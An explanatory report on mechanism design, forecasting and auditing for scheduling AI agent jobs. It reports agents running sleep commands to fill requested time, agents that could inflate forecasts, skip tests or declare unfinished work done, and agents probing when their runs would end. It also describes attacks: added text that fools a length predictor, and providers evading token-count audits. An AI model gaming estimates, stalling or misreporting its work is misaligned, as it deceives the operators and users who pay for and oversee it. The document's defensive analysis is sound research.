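The simple rule minimizes total machine time but can finish a batch very late. Suppose four jobs each take 60 minutes on one machine and 66 on any of three others. The rule sends all four to the fastest machine, which finishes after 240 minutes. Running one job on each machine would finish the batch in 66 minutes. With n machines, the batch can take up to n times as long as necessary.

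Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful rule for n machines can guarantee better than n times the shortest possible time, and Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács have since proved it. Rules that choose partly at random can do better. In *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling*, Li (2026) proved that the best possible guarantee for seven or more machines is (n + 1)/2 times the shortest possible time, if honest reporting only has to be each machine's best strategy on average over the random choices. For ten machines, that is 5.5 times instead of 10.

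These are worst cases. In the example, every job is almost equally fast on all four machines, while Li's proof uses jobs that are fast on only one or two machines and very slow on the rest. Real batches may do better, but the results still suggest that an operator who wants batches to finish early should measure vendors' speeds on sample jobs instead of paying vendors to reveal them.

### Payments that depend on the run itself

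All these rules assume that participants know how long a job will take. *Mechanism Design for Scheduling with Uncertain Execution Time* (Conitzer and Vidali, 2014) assumes that they know only the probability of each possible length. Participants' payments depend on the probabilities they report and on the time the job actually takes. If the others report honestly and work at full effort, each participant does best by doing the same. Conitzer and Vidali note that one version pays nothing to a participant who fails to finish, which protects an operator from vendors that promise more than they can do.

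The proof requires that a running job's chance of finishing in the next minute never falls as time passes. An agent going in circles would violate this, because an hour without progress makes it less likely to finish in the next minute.

Babaioff, Lempel and colleagues (2022), in *Truthful Online Scheduling of Cloud Workloads under Uncertainty*, designed a similar system for cloud customers. Each customer reports how long the job might take and how likely each duration is, when the job may be ready to start, and what finishing by each time is worth. The platform posts prices, chooses the best plan for the customer at those prices, and can charge for actual use.

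Suppose an hour costs $2 by day and $1 at night, and a job takes one hour nine times in ten and ten hours otherwise. The job averages 1.9 hours, so its expected cost is $1.90 higher by day. If having the result today is worth an extra $3 to the customer, the platform runs the job by day and the customer is $1.10 better off than if it had waited. If the customer claimed that the job always takes ten hours, running it by day would appear to cost $10 more. The platform would then wait until night, and the customer would lose the $1.10. False reports can't lower the prices, so they can only lead the platform to choose a worse plan.

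Because job lengths are random, the platform will occasionally run out of capacity and have to evict jobs. If it evicted every job, a customer who expected a shortage could gain by misrepresenting a job to get it finished beforehand. Babaioff and colleagues therefore have the platform evict the most recently submitted jobs first. A job's risk of eviction is then fixed when its owner submits it, and the platform can account for that risk when it chooses the plan.

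A customer is guaranteed to gain at most a small amount by lying, provided the platform is much larger than any single job. The total value of the finished jobs is guaranteed to be within a constant factor of the best possible only if the platform knows in advance what kinds of requests to expect and learns each job's length when the job is ready to start. An agent's run doesn't meet the condition on job length. Without those two conditions, the guarantee on total value weakens with the logarithm of the longest job length and of the spread in job values.

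### A charge that asks for a chosen quantile

An operator who needs a single number for a reservation can use a simpler charge. Let q be the reported time and X the actual time. The user pays a for each minute over the report and b for each reserved minute left unused. The expected charge is

a × E[max(X − q, 0)] + b × E[max(q − X, 0)].

This has the same form as the operator's cost of a reservation, with a in place of the cost of a missing minute and b in place of the cost of an idle one. The cheapest report therefore satisfies the same condition:

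P(X ≤ q) = a / (a + b).

With a at 9 cents and b at 1 cent, nine runs in ten would finish within that time. If the operator sets the charges equal to those costs, the user's cheapest report is also the best reservation.

Averaged over the ten equally likely run lengths used earlier, from 2 to 50 minutes, reporting 24 minutes costs the user 37.5 cents and reporting 10 minutes costs 55.5 cents. This 18-cent difference can deter the user from reporting 10 minutes only if the user gains less than 18 cents in other ways from the lower report.

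A queue that favours short estimates provides such a gain. If each minute off the estimate is worth s to the user in earlier service, adding a minute has to save s more to be worthwhile, so the best report satisfies

P(X ≤ q) = (a − s) / (a + b).

At 2 cents a minute, the user would report the 70th percentile instead of the 90th. Multiplying both charges by ten raises the report to the 88th percentile. The ratio of the charges sets the quantile, and their size determines how far other incentives can shift the report away from it. An operator who uses one estimate for both the queue and the reservation therefore needs higher charges than one who uses a separate estimate for each.

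With high charges, even an honest user pays more when a job's length is hard to predict. If the charges in the example were ten times as large, the user would pay $3.75 per run on average, while someone with perfectly predictable jobs would pay nothing. Users might therefore avoid exploratory work. Returning the proceeds as lower base prices would keep the total bill down, but users with predictable jobs would gain at the expense of the others.

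### When the reporter controls the outcome

The charge works for a weather forecaster, who can't affect the weather, but an agent can make its own forecast come true. Suppose a user has reported 24 minutes and the agent finishes after 10. Stopping then costs 14 cents for the unused time, while working or sleeping for another 14 minutes costs nothing.

An agent could avoid the charge altogether by reporting 50 minutes and stretching every run to 50. Its forecasts would be perfect, but ten runs with the lengths in the example would occupy the machine for 500 minutes instead of 125. GPT-6 Astra has already run sleep commands to fill a requested time, so stretching runs wouldn't require any new ability.

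Charging for total use as well removes the gain from stretching the run. If each minute of the run costs c, stretching it by a minute saves b but adds c, so the agent gains nothing when c is at least b. The charge for use doesn't depend on the report, so the best report is still the same quantile. At 2 cents per minute of use, stopping after 10 minutes costs 34 cents and stretching to 24 minutes costs 48.

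Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, solved a version of this problem for software teams. A worker knows something about a task, a manager forecasts how long it will take, and the worker can then work at full speed or slow down. Scoring forecasts by their squared error gives the pair an incentive to choose a high forecast and have the worker slow down to match it. Adding a reward for speed only to the worker's score doesn't solve the problem if it also gives the worker a better score when the forecast is high, because the worker would then hide any reason to expect an early finish.

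Bacon and colleagues identified all the smooth scoring rules that avoid these problems. The scores have to make the average completion time the best forecast, and they have to fall, or at least not rise, as the actual time increases. One such score is

k × (2xq − q² − 2Mx),

where x is the actual time, q the forecast, M the longest time allowed and k any positive number. With M at 60 minutes, k at 0.01 and a forecast of 30, finishing in 20 minutes scores −21 and stretching the task to 30 scores −27. Under the squared error, with the same k, the scores would be −1 and 0, so stretching would pay. Giving this score to both the worker and the manager also removes any gain from colluding, which matters when a user and an agent could settle on a convenient forecast together.

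This solution assumes that the worker can't finish faster than full effort allows and can't claim that an unfinished task is done. Both assumptions fit agents poorly, because an agent can skip the tests, or stop at a worse result and call it finished. Charging for every minute makes such shortcuts more attractive, so the operator also has to check the work, for example by withholding payment until the code passes tests that the agent can't edit.

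Operators can also prevent stretching by hiding the forecast from the session that does the work, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did in *AgentTime*. But a user who will pay for unused time can still copy the forecast into the prompt.

### Sharing a machine without money

Departments and research clusters often can't charge their users, but they can hold participants to their reports instead. In *The Anarchy of Scheduling Without Money* (2016), a machine that reports a longer time than it needs must spend at least the reported time on the job, which discourages its owner from overstating. The paper's truthful rule finishes a batch on n machines within n times the shortest possible time, and the known lower bound for such rules is (n + 1)/2 times the shortest. For agents, though, this enforcement would create the idle time that an operator wants to avoid.

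Another approach is to promise each user a minimum chance of finishing. When all jobs have the same deadline, Feige and Tennenholtz define a user's fair share as roughly the chance that their job would finish if everyone else's jobs were like it. Suppose ten users share a machine for 20 hours, and each job has a 30 percent chance of finishing within two hours and a 90 percent chance within four. If five of the jobs get four hours each, an average of 4.5 will finish, so each user's fair share is 45 percent. One of their truthful rules guarantees every user at least half their fair share, whatever the others report.

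The drawback is that the machine sometimes stands idle while jobs are waiting. Feige and Tennenholtz proved that, with n users, a truthful rule that never leaves the machine idle and never pauses a job can't guarantee users even 10/n of their fair share, which is a tenth for 100 users.

Lin, Onyeze and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation*, use virtual accounts for research groups that share a cluster over a long period. Every period, each group receives a job, and the cluster can run one job in total. Jobs wait in the groups' queues but may expire. The procedure in each period is as follows:

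1. Each group reports how many important jobs it has waiting. With n groups, an important job is one in the top 1/n of that group's own jobs.
2. The operator picks a group at random from those that reported at least one, and the group runs its best job.
3. A program estimates how much each report changed the number of important jobs that every other group can expect to run.
4. It records these effects in a separate account for each pair of groups. A group that has done too much harm to another temporarily has to report zero.

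A group that claims to have important jobs in every period soon reaches the limit, while an honest group usually doesn't, because on average its reports don't affect the other groups.

The benchmark is an ideal in which each of the n groups runs the best 1/n of its jobs without waiting. Even a planner with full information can't guarantee every group this much. With four groups and jobs that expire immediately, it can guarantee at most 68 percent of the ideal, because sometimes nobody has an important job. The fraction approaches 100 percent as jobs stay useful for longer. The accounts guarantee an honest group the same fraction, minus a loss that grows with the square root of n times the number of periods, even if all the other groups conspire against it.

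That loss makes the guarantee worthless when there are few periods. If the most valuable job has a value of 1, each of n groups has an ideal total of at most T/n over T periods, while the loss is about √(nT), ignoring constants and logarithms. For ten groups, the loss equals that maximum at 1,000 periods. The guarantee is useful only well beyond 1,000 periods, so it could suit a cluster that runs thousands of agent jobs a month but not one that runs a few large jobs a week.

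The model also leaves out differences in runtime, since every job takes exactly one period. Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos, three of the researchers who designed the accounts, had earlier studied requests that last several periods, but those requests can't wait in a queue. An operator of agents needs a rule that handles both long jobs and queues. Until one exists, the accounts are better suited to finding out which jobs are important than how long they will take.

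### Learned rules and participants who learn

An allocation rule can also be learned from past or simulated demand. Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, trained a neural network to accept or reject jobs as they arrive. They designed it so that reporting a higher value can never lower a job's chance of acceptance, and reporting a longer duration or larger demand can never raise it. The user pays the critical value for an accepted job, which is the lowest reported value at which the network would still accept it. A separate program finds this value by search. The network is monotone by design, so the guarantee of truthfulness doesn't depend on how well it was trained.

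Dehghan and colleagues tested their network in a simulation with four types of resource, designed around a pattern that a simpler learned rule can't represent. The network achieved 97.8 percent of an upper bound on the total value of finished jobs, compared with 93.8 percent for the simpler rule and 89.0 percent for accepting jobs in order of arrival. In another simulation, with a single resource, their network reached 91.2 percent and a different monotone network reached 94.6 percent. Truthfulness therefore seems to reduce total value only slightly in these simulations, but operators can't assume that this particular network is the best choice.

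The proof assumes that the owner knows the job's exact duration and gets no value from unfinished work. The owner of an agent job doesn't know the duration, and very often doesn't know whether a partial result will be useful. They would choose what duration to report by weighing the chance of finishing against the higher payment. The report would then depend on the job's value as well as its likely length, so the operator couldn't treat it as a forecast.

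Repeated allocation creates another opportunity to cheat, because a report in one round can affect the price in later rounds. Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025), in *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, simulated participants that learned by trial and error over games of 1,000 rounds. Under a standard method that adjusts internal prices after every round, the participants learned to misreport what the resource was worth to them, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

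Dai and colleagues restored nearly truthful reports by charging payments that remove the immediate gain from lying, keeping internal prices fixed for long stretches, and making some allocations at random so that a false report risked an immediate loss. In their model, the planner sees how much of each resource a request will consume before deciding, so participants can lie only about its value. An operator of agents usually doesn't know in advance how much a task will consume.

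The idea of keeping prices fixed for a while could still be useful for correcting forecasts. If an operator recalculates each user's correction factor after every run, a user can submit a few small jobs with inflated forecasts to lower the factor, then get a large job treated as short. If the operator instead updated the factors once a month, using a large number of runs, this would take longer and require more inflated jobs.

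In *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026) studied markets where AI agents buy services from one another and each participant pays for the value it takes away from the others. These payments make honesty the best choice if the market finds the best possible allocation. A simple rule can find that allocation when the sets of services that depend on shared resources are either nested or separate. The sets cross if, for example, one processor supports services A and B while one data store supports B and C. In the study's simulations, a single crossing made the allocation fall short of the best in 14.7 percent of rounds under high load, and the payments no longer guaranteed that honesty was the best choice. An operator who attaches a textbook payment formula to an approximate scheduler should therefore not assume that the guarantee still holds.

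### Whether the theory fits AI agents

A truthful mechanism removes the reason to lie, but it can't give participants knowledge they lack. An agent that expects to need 15 minutes and finishes in five will give the same forecast even under the best payment rule. The operator still has to use a log to correct honest errors. The simplest approach is probably to show the user the corrected forecast, let the user change it, and base the charges on the final number.

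The theory also assumes that whoever makes the report bears the consequences. AI agents usually have no money, so the charge has to apply to someone or something else. It suits vendors best, because they receive payments, handle many jobs and can change how their agents make forecasts. A contract with the quantile charge, a price for total use and a test of the result would give a vendor good reason to improve its forecasts.

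Charging users is less certain to help. A user who pays the bill has a reason to check the agent's estimate against earlier runs, but an employee whose company pays may not care, and may know no better than the agent how long the job will take. In the earlier experiment, rewarding cluster users for better estimates had little effect on average accuracy, which suggests that charging users would help only if they also had useful records to consult.

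Future quotas could replace money, as in the virtual accounts for research groups. They have to belong to the user or project, because an agent's session ends with the job and its debts don't affect the next session. Even if the harness showed the agent the quota, the agent would respond only if it had been trained to take such limits into account.

A developer could train the agent directly by using the negative of the quantile charge as a reward, since the charge is a standard formula for training statistical models to predict quantiles. But if the agent forecasts and does the work in the same training session, the reward also teaches it to prolong the work. Training on recorded runs avoids this, because the agent can't change how long a finished run took. Most operators rent their models and can't train them, so they would depend on the vendor to do it.

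Operators can also stop asking users for a job's length. Babaioff and colleagues suggest that the platform's prediction software could supply some or all of the probabilities. Users would then report only how much a job is worth and how urgently they need it. They could still influence the prediction, for example by wording a large task like a small one, and the operator would have to check the metered records for this.

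## Adversarial tests and audits: gaming an estimate and checking actual use

A user who can't edit a forecast may still be able to change it by rewording the request. *Jumping the Line* (Dai, Shahout and Sharif, 2026) tested this on TRAIL, a system that schedules single model responses. After the model has processed a request, a small predictor uses the model's internal state to estimate how long the response will be. The scheduler then favours the requests with the least estimated output left.

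### Rewording a request to get served sooner

Dai and colleagues lowered the predicted length by adding a short piece of text to each request. Choosing the text required access to the internals of the model and the predictor, which customers of a commercial service don't have. But text prepared for one model also lowered another model's predictions, by 25 percent when transferred one way and 59 percent the other way, so a customer could prepare the text on an open model instead.

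The added text cut the predicted length by an average of 73 to 83 percent on a set of everyday instructions, depending on the model, but by only 7 to 33 percent on a set of open-ended chats.

The predictor was poor to begin with. On unaltered instructions for Llama-3-8B, the model in the scheduling tests, its predictions were about 350 tokens too low on average and had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the actual lengths. Dai and colleagues also trained a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.91 on new requests, but the attack worked on that one too. The average prediction fell from 416 tokens to 48, while the average response fell only from 426 to 346. So an operator can't assume that a predictor that is accurate on honest requests is hard to fool.

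In each scheduling trial, 25 requests, five of them altered, arrived almost together at a server that could work on 16 at a time. The altered requests finished 1.53 times as fast as in their original form and moved up 4.5 places on average.

Most of this gain probably didn't come from jumping the queue, because the altered requests also got shorter responses. In a separate set of trials, they finished 1.43 times as fast under TRAIL and 1.22 times as fast even when the server took requests in order of arrival. When the researchers gave the scheduler the false prediction without altering the text, the requests finished 1.10 times as fast. When the server had room for 64 requests at a time, the false prediction didn't speed them up, as expected if all 25 can run at once.

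The 20 unaltered requests moved back by about one place on average, and their average completion time hardly changed. But 43 percent of them finished later than they otherwise would have, and the worst-affected 5 percent took at least about 1.45 times as long.

The attack also made the answers worse. A judge model preferred Llama-3-8B's answers to the reference answers in 84 percent of comparisons before the attack and 23 percent after it. For the other three models, the share fell by 15 to 31 percentage points. Few users would accept such a drop in quality for a slightly earlier place in the queue, though a better attack might do less damage.

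Dai and colleagues tested two defences. Rounding every prediction up to a multiple of 128 tokens reduced the attacker's speedup from 1.42 to 1.25, and the slowdown of the worst-affected other requests from 1.43 to 1.13. Treating every prediction below 120 tokens as 120 reduced the speedup from 1.43 to 1.20, but the share of other requests that finished late rose from 37 to 59 percent. Both reduced speedups are close to the 1.22 that altered requests had without any predictions, so the defences may have removed most of the queue-jumping, though this is uncertain with only five workloads. Rounding is similar to the wide job classes suggested earlier for rough forecasts.

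Updating the prediction during the response should also help. Among responses that reached 256 tokens, the gap between the honest and the manipulated prediction shrank from 95 tokens at the start to 20. A scheduler that updates an agent's forecast after every call would probably limit the gain from manipulation in the same way, but these tests covered only single responses.

### Whether agents shade their own estimates

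An agent might also skew its own forecast to gain something. No published experiment seems to test this directly for time, tokens or machine-hours.

The closest evidence concerns preferences, which are a different kind of report from a resource forecast. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), language models ranked the partners they wanted, and a fixed procedure matched them. Under the Boston mechanism, which favours whoever ranked a partner first, the models that misreported their preferences got better partners. Under EADA, another procedure, misreporting often left them worse off. So models can misreport to their advantage when they know the rule and the others' preferences.

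Asking for too much isn't always strategic either. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly decided whether to request shared capacity. It suggests that the agents saw patterns in a few rounds of history and, because they reasoned alike, often requested capacity at the same time. An operator who saw only the requests might mistake this for gaming.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation which reported that agents had probed when their runs would end.

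A direct test could extend the earlier idea of mentioning a cap in only one of two fresh sessions. The task and the question would stay the same, and each prompt would end with one of these sentences:

- The system records estimates in a log.
- The system starts jobs with lower estimates first.
- The system stops a job when it reaches its estimate.

An agent that skews its forecasts to help its job should give lower ones with the second sentence and higher ones with the third. The first sentence is a control, needed because any added sentence can change what an agent does. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) added an irrelevant sentence to the prompts of coding agents working under a token cap, and the agents' success rate rose by 7.2 percentage points.

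The researchers would write several paraphrases of each sentence. Changing the consequence would have to shift forecasts clearly more than paraphrasing does, since changing a single word moved forecasts by 7 to 11 percent in *AgentTime*. If repeated forecasts for one task typically vary by a factor of 1.5, a test with 50 tasks and four sessions per sentence would measure the shift to within about 8 percent. A shift of 25 percent would then be hard to attribute to chance or wording.

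A shift in the forecasts could still have an innocent explanation. An agent told about a cutoff may think the operator wants to know how much time to allow, so the researchers should ask for the time that the run has an even chance of exceeding. An agent told about the queue may forecast less time because it plans to do less work. To check this, the researchers would have to run the tasks under each rule. If the runs get shorter by as much as the forecasts, the forecasts were honest.

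### Clocks and usage records

Even without knowing whether an estimate was honest, an operator can check what the run actually used. Each check has gaps:

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clock outside the sandbox | False statements about how long a run took | Whether the agent worked, waited or slept |
| Provider's usage record | False statements about tokens used | Miscounting by the provider |
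| Cap checked before each call | Spending above the limit | Whether the run was about to succeed |
| Detector for idle or repeated work | Sleep commands, repeated edits with no progress | Useless work that looks varied |
| Independent predictor | Estimates far from those for similar jobs | Moderate padding, misleading requests |

A meter can't show whether a run needed everything it used. In one run from *$R^3$-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents divide a budget among several problems, DeepSeek-Chat had ten actions for six problems. It used all ten trying to repair one wrong program and solved nothing. In separate tests, four of the other problems had each taken as few as two actions, so eight actions could have solved all four. The researchers knew this only because they had also run each problem on its own with different budgets. Operators can do the same with a small sample of jobs.

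The measured time should also include any jobs the agent leaves running. The timer in *AgentTime* stopped when the session ended. This was right for a test of agents, but it would miss a background job that keeps a rented machine busy. An operator who pays for machine-hours should keep timing until the machine is released.

A usage record from a reseller needs an additional check. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten gateways, services that pass requests to model vendors. For GPT-4o, eight charged exactly what their published prices and reported token counts implied, as did the official service. The other two charged 7.6 and 62.8 percent more.

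A bill can also match the published prices and still be high. Seven of the ten gateways reported no cached input, while the official service cached about half the input. This made little difference in the test, where output accounted for most of the cost, but it could be very expensive for agents. In the earlier example of a 40-call run, input cost almost ten times as much without caching.

The record may even name the wrong model. At one gateway, a classifier attributed only 13 percent of the responses sold as GPT-5 to that model, compared with 97 percent on the official service. The classifier can make mistakes, but a gap this large suggests that the gateway often used a different model. If so, an operator's log of GPT-5 runs would be a poor basis for forecasts, even if the gateway counted every token correctly.

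### Caps that stop a run and budgets that only inform it

A harness that checks token use only after each call can exceed the cap by a whole call, which may be 100,000 tokens late in a long run. Nabi and colleagues built a harness that, before each call, adds the tokens used so far, the call's expected input and 512 tokens for the response, and ends the run if the total exceeds the cap. If an agent makes several calls at once, the harness also has to deduct each call's expected use from the remaining budget before sending the next, because calls that pass the check separately could exceed the cap together.

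Nabi and colleagues used this harness to test whether it helps to tell an agent about its budget. The agents repaired small programs and could try up to ten times, getting the number of passed tests after each attempt. In the main comparison, the budget was typically 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, and each row of the table covers 544 runs:

| | Programs fixed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
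| No budget | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget mentioned but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Budget enforced but not mentioned | 53.5% | 630 |
| Budget enforced, irrelevant sentence added | 60.7% | 602 |
| Budget enforced and mentioned | 57.9% | 609 |

Mentioning the token budget without enforcing it reduced token use by only 8 percent, and the agents used about six times that budget. Enforcing it cut use by 94 percent but also lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. When the budget was enforced, mentioning it was no better than adding an irrelevant sentence, with a success rate 2.8 points lower (95 percent interval from 6.2 points lower to 0.7 points higher).

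The cap was probably much tighter than necessary. A quarter of the runs without a budget continued until they hit a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, and those runs must have used most of the tokens. A cap of 5,000 would probably have kept most of the savings and stopped fewer runs that were about to succeed.

The study used small open models and allowed only two attempts, which left little to plan. Stronger agents with larger budgets may make better use of the information. GPT-6 Astra, for example, keeps close to a requested duration without enforcement. But a token budget stated in the prompt is no substitute for a cap until the operator has seen the agent keep to such a budget on similar jobs.

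Anthropic's dollar limit caps spending on agent sessions. Commercial model services also typically stop each response at an output limit, but an agent can still run up a large bill over many calls. SWE-agent, a research harness for coding, has a dollar limit for each task. When a run exceeds it, the harness submits whatever edits the agent has made, so the operator doesn't lose all the work.

Some budget settings may only tell the model how much to use, without enforcing a limit. An operator can test this by setting the budget far below what a task needs and checking whether metered use stops there.

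### Idle time, repeated work and implausible estimates

An operator can detect idling by looking for periods in which the agent makes no model calls and the machine's processor does almost nothing. This would catch the sleep commands that some agents in *AgentTime* ran to fill a requested hour. But an agent waiting for a large download or a job on another machine looks the same, so idling is a better reason to check a run than to stop it.

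Repetition is harder to judge. A detector that flags an agent for editing the same file many times without passing more tests would probably have caught the DeepSeek-Chat run before it used up all ten actions, but it would also flag some ordinary debugging. Re-checking finished work, which was more common than sleeping in Astra's runs, uses tokens and processor time like any other work. Repeating an identical check is probably unnecessary if the files haven't changed since the last one.

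An independent predictor can show before a run starts that an estimate is unusual, but how much padding it can detect depends on the kind of job. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, TokenCast's average error before a run of GPT-5.4 was 4.2 percent of average use on questions about long documents, 15.8 percent on academic questions and about 30 percent on software bugs. An estimate padded by 20 percent would stand out on the document questions but not on the software bugs.

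Padding is easier to see over many jobs. Suppose a user pads every estimate by half, and honest estimates typically differ from the prediction by a factor of two in either direction. A single padded estimate would look ordinary. But if the errors are independent, the geometric mean of the estimate-to-prediction ratio over 50 honest jobs should be within about 20 percent of its usual level, so padding by half would be noticeable. A high average could also mean that the agent overestimates that user's kind of work, so the fairest comparison is with other users who give the same agent similar jobs.

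*Jumping the Line* shows that users can mislead a predictor that relies on the text of the request. Records of past runs are harder to manipulate, because a user has to pay for real runs to change them.

### Whether the provider's token count is right

An operator can time an agent's work but usually has to accept the provider's token count. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes documentation from OpenAI and Google saying that both companies charge for reasoning tokens as well as the visible answer. Users typically see only a summary of that reasoning, so they can't count the tokens themselves. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how a provider could exploit this by inflating the number of hidden tokens or hidden calls.

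Even visible text doesn't have a unique token count, because a model can split the same words in different ways. In an example from *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), a provider bills the words "Tangier, Morocco" as seven tokens instead of four. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) proves that a provider has an incentive to misreport the split unless prices are proportional to the number of characters. Users could check a per-character bill for visible text, but not for hidden reasoning.

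Researchers have proposed several audits of reported token counts. In *CoIn* (2025), the provider commits to a fingerprint of the hidden text, and a third party checks the count and whether sampled passages fit the answer. It detected up to 94.7 percent of inflated counts. *Predictive Auditing* estimates the hidden length from the question and the answer. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token* applies a statistical test to the counts a provider reports for visible text across many requests.

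Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, simulated dishonest providers and got past all three:

- Against CoIn, a provider that submitted repeated copies of its real reasoning inflated the count by 1,469 percent on average without detection. An honest bill of $100 would become about $1,569.
- Against the length estimate, a provider that supplied the auditor's training data raised the estimates by 247 percent on average for answers containing a chosen phrase. Rewriting answers to be longer raised them by only 30 percent.
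- Against the statistical test, a provider that slightly understated most counts and greatly overstated a few inflated the total by 51 percent.

These results show how much a dishonest provider could misreport without being caught, but they aren't evidence that any provider does this. Hoque and colleagues attribute the failures to audits that rely on evidence from the provider being audited. Protected hardware that counts tokens and signs the result would solve the problem for visible text. For hidden reasoning, a provider could feed padding through the counter, so the count also has to be tied to the computation that produced the answer.

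*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenProv, a prototype for agents that reach providers through a reseller. Suppose an agent makes two calls, and the reseller bills the first twice and leaves out the second. Both entries refer to a real call, so checking each receipt on its own finds nothing wrong. TokenProv has the parties sign a record when they pass on a call, and it requires exactly one receipt for every call that a provider accepted. It rejected all 1,600 attempted frauds in its test, and throughput stayed between 94 and 107 percent of normal.

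That speed was measured with receipts that the provider only signs. A signature identifies who reported a count but doesn't prove that the count is right. To prove that, TokenProv needs protected hardware or a cryptographic proof, which the provider can produce later if someone requests an audit. An operator can't adopt any of this without the provider's cooperation.

A provider can also count tokens honestly but make the model write more than necessary, which an audit of the token count would not detect. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried five ways of doing this, such as adding a hidden instruction, on four open models. Each made responses more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by an average of only 1.9 percentage points.

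Their own audit sends each of 20 questions twice, once as written and once with an addition that encourages a longer answer. A normal service's answers get much longer the second time, while a service that already inflates its answers has little room to lengthen them. In tests on the open models, the false alarm rate averaged below 2 percent.

The audit flagged 7 of 15 real services that resell GPT models. Chen and colleagues say this isn't conclusive, and the evidence looks weak. Six of the seven scored exactly at the threshold. All seven advertised GPT-5.4 or newer models, while the four services that advertised GPT-4o mini scored zero. The researchers had set the threshold using open models, so the newer GPT models may respond differently to the added text. Running the audit on OpenAI's own service with the same models would help settle this.

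## Fairness among users who share the same capacity

Two users share a machine, and each submits ten 10-minute jobs. One uses GPT-5.6 Sol, whose forecasts are about three times too high, so its jobs are forecast to take 30 minutes. The other uses Fable 5.1, whose forecasts are about 1.3 times too high, so its jobs are forecast to take 13. A scheduler that runs the shortest forecast first therefore runs all of the Fable user's jobs before any of the Sol user's. The Fable user's jobs finish after 55 minutes on average, and the Sol user's after 155. If the scheduler alternated between the two users, the averages would be 100 and 110 minutes.

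Nobody has lied, and the operator may not notice, because the average over all twenty jobs is 105 minutes either way. Real forecasts scatter, which weakens the effect. If errors are lognormal and independent, with the scatter measured in *AgentTime*, the Fable user's job would go first in about seven pairs out of ten. Dividing each agent's forecasts by its own bias removes most of this advantage. But if an agent overestimates one user's kind of work more than usual, that user would still tend to go last, unless the operator has enough past runs to correct for that too.

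Users can get more by deliberately exaggerating their needs if the operator shares capacity in proportion to requests. Suppose two users share 100 machine-hours and each needs 60. If both request 60, each gets 50. If one requests 180 instead, that user gets 75, which is 15 more than they can use, and the other gets 25. If the operator divides the hours equally, up to what each user requests, both get 50 whether or not one of them exaggerates.

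### Max-min shares and dominant resource fairness

Max-min fairness divides capacity equally but gives no user more than they requested, which makes the smallest shares as large as possible. If three users request 20, 40 and 60 of the 100 available machine-hours, an equal share would be 33.3 hours, so the first user gets the full 20. The other two split the remaining 80 and get 40 each.

The operator needs to know only how much capacity each user wants. Users don't get any more useful hours by asking for more than they need, but an honest overestimate can still hurt the others. If the first user's agent forecasts 60 hours instead of 20, all three users get 33.3. The first leaves 13.3 hours unused, and the others lose 6.7 hours each. The operator can avoid most of this loss by reassigning unused capacity as soon as a run ends. The operator also has to assign shares to users or projects, not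 to individual agents, so that nobody gains by splitting work among several agents.

Agent runs usually need several resources at once. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extends max-min fairness to this case. A user's dominant resource is the one they use the largest fraction of, and the rule equalizes those fractions across users.

Suppose a cluster has 100 processors and 400 gigabytes of memory. Each of Ann's runs needs one processor and 16 gigabytes, or 4 percent of the memory. Each of Ben's needs four processors and 4 gigabytes, or 4 percent of the processors. Under dominant resource fairness, each can have 20 runs going at once. Ann then uses 80 percent of the memory and Ben 80 percent of the processors, and nothing is idle. Giving each user half of the processors and memory would allow only 12 runs each.

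Exaggerating doesn't help here either. If Ann claimed that each run needed five processors, processors would become her dominant resource and she would get 10 runs instead of 20. The rule requires an estimate of what each run uses at any moment, but not of how long the run will last.

Ghodsi and colleagues gave two examples of users who gamed simpler rules. A Yahoo cluster had separate slots for the two stages of a data-processing job. One user noticed that the first-stage slots were crowded and wrote jobs that did all their work in the second stage. Another company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, so users added infinite loops to their programs. An operator who rewards high utilization could easily get similar busywork from agents, since some already re-check finished work to fill the time.

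### Charging tokens as the server processes them

A model server can't divide its capacity by request if nobody knows how long the responses will be. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, solved this with a virtual token counter, which charges users for tokens only as the server processes them. It works as follows:

1. Each user has a counter. The server starts the next request from the waiting user with the lowest counter.
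2. When a request starts, the server adds one point to that user's counter for each input token.
3. It adds two points for each output token as the model generates it, because output takes more work.
4. When a user returns after a quiet period, the server raises their counter to at least the lowest among the users already waiting, so they can't save up credit.

A response that turns out to be long raises its user's counter while the model is still writing it. The difference in bias between Sol and Fable in the opening example would therefore not affect who goes next.

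If two users always have requests waiting, the difference in the service they receive never exceeds a fixed limit, however long they wait. For a server with room for 10,000 tokens, as in the main tests, the limit is 40,000 points, or 20,000 output tokens. Sheng and colleagues proved that no scheduler can guarantee a limit lower than half of this if it keeps the server full and never interrupts a response.

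They also replayed ten minutes of traffic from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, treating each of its 27 models as a user. The gap in the table measures how far users fell behind the best-served user, leaving out service they hadn't asked for:

| Rule | Average gap | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 434 | 777 |
| Token counter | 252 | 779 |
| Token counter with lengths forecast from the last five requests | 240 | 773 |
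| Token counter with exact lengths | 228 | 781 |
| Limit of 5 requests per minute | 84 | 340 |
| Limit of 20 requests per minute | 196 | 694 |
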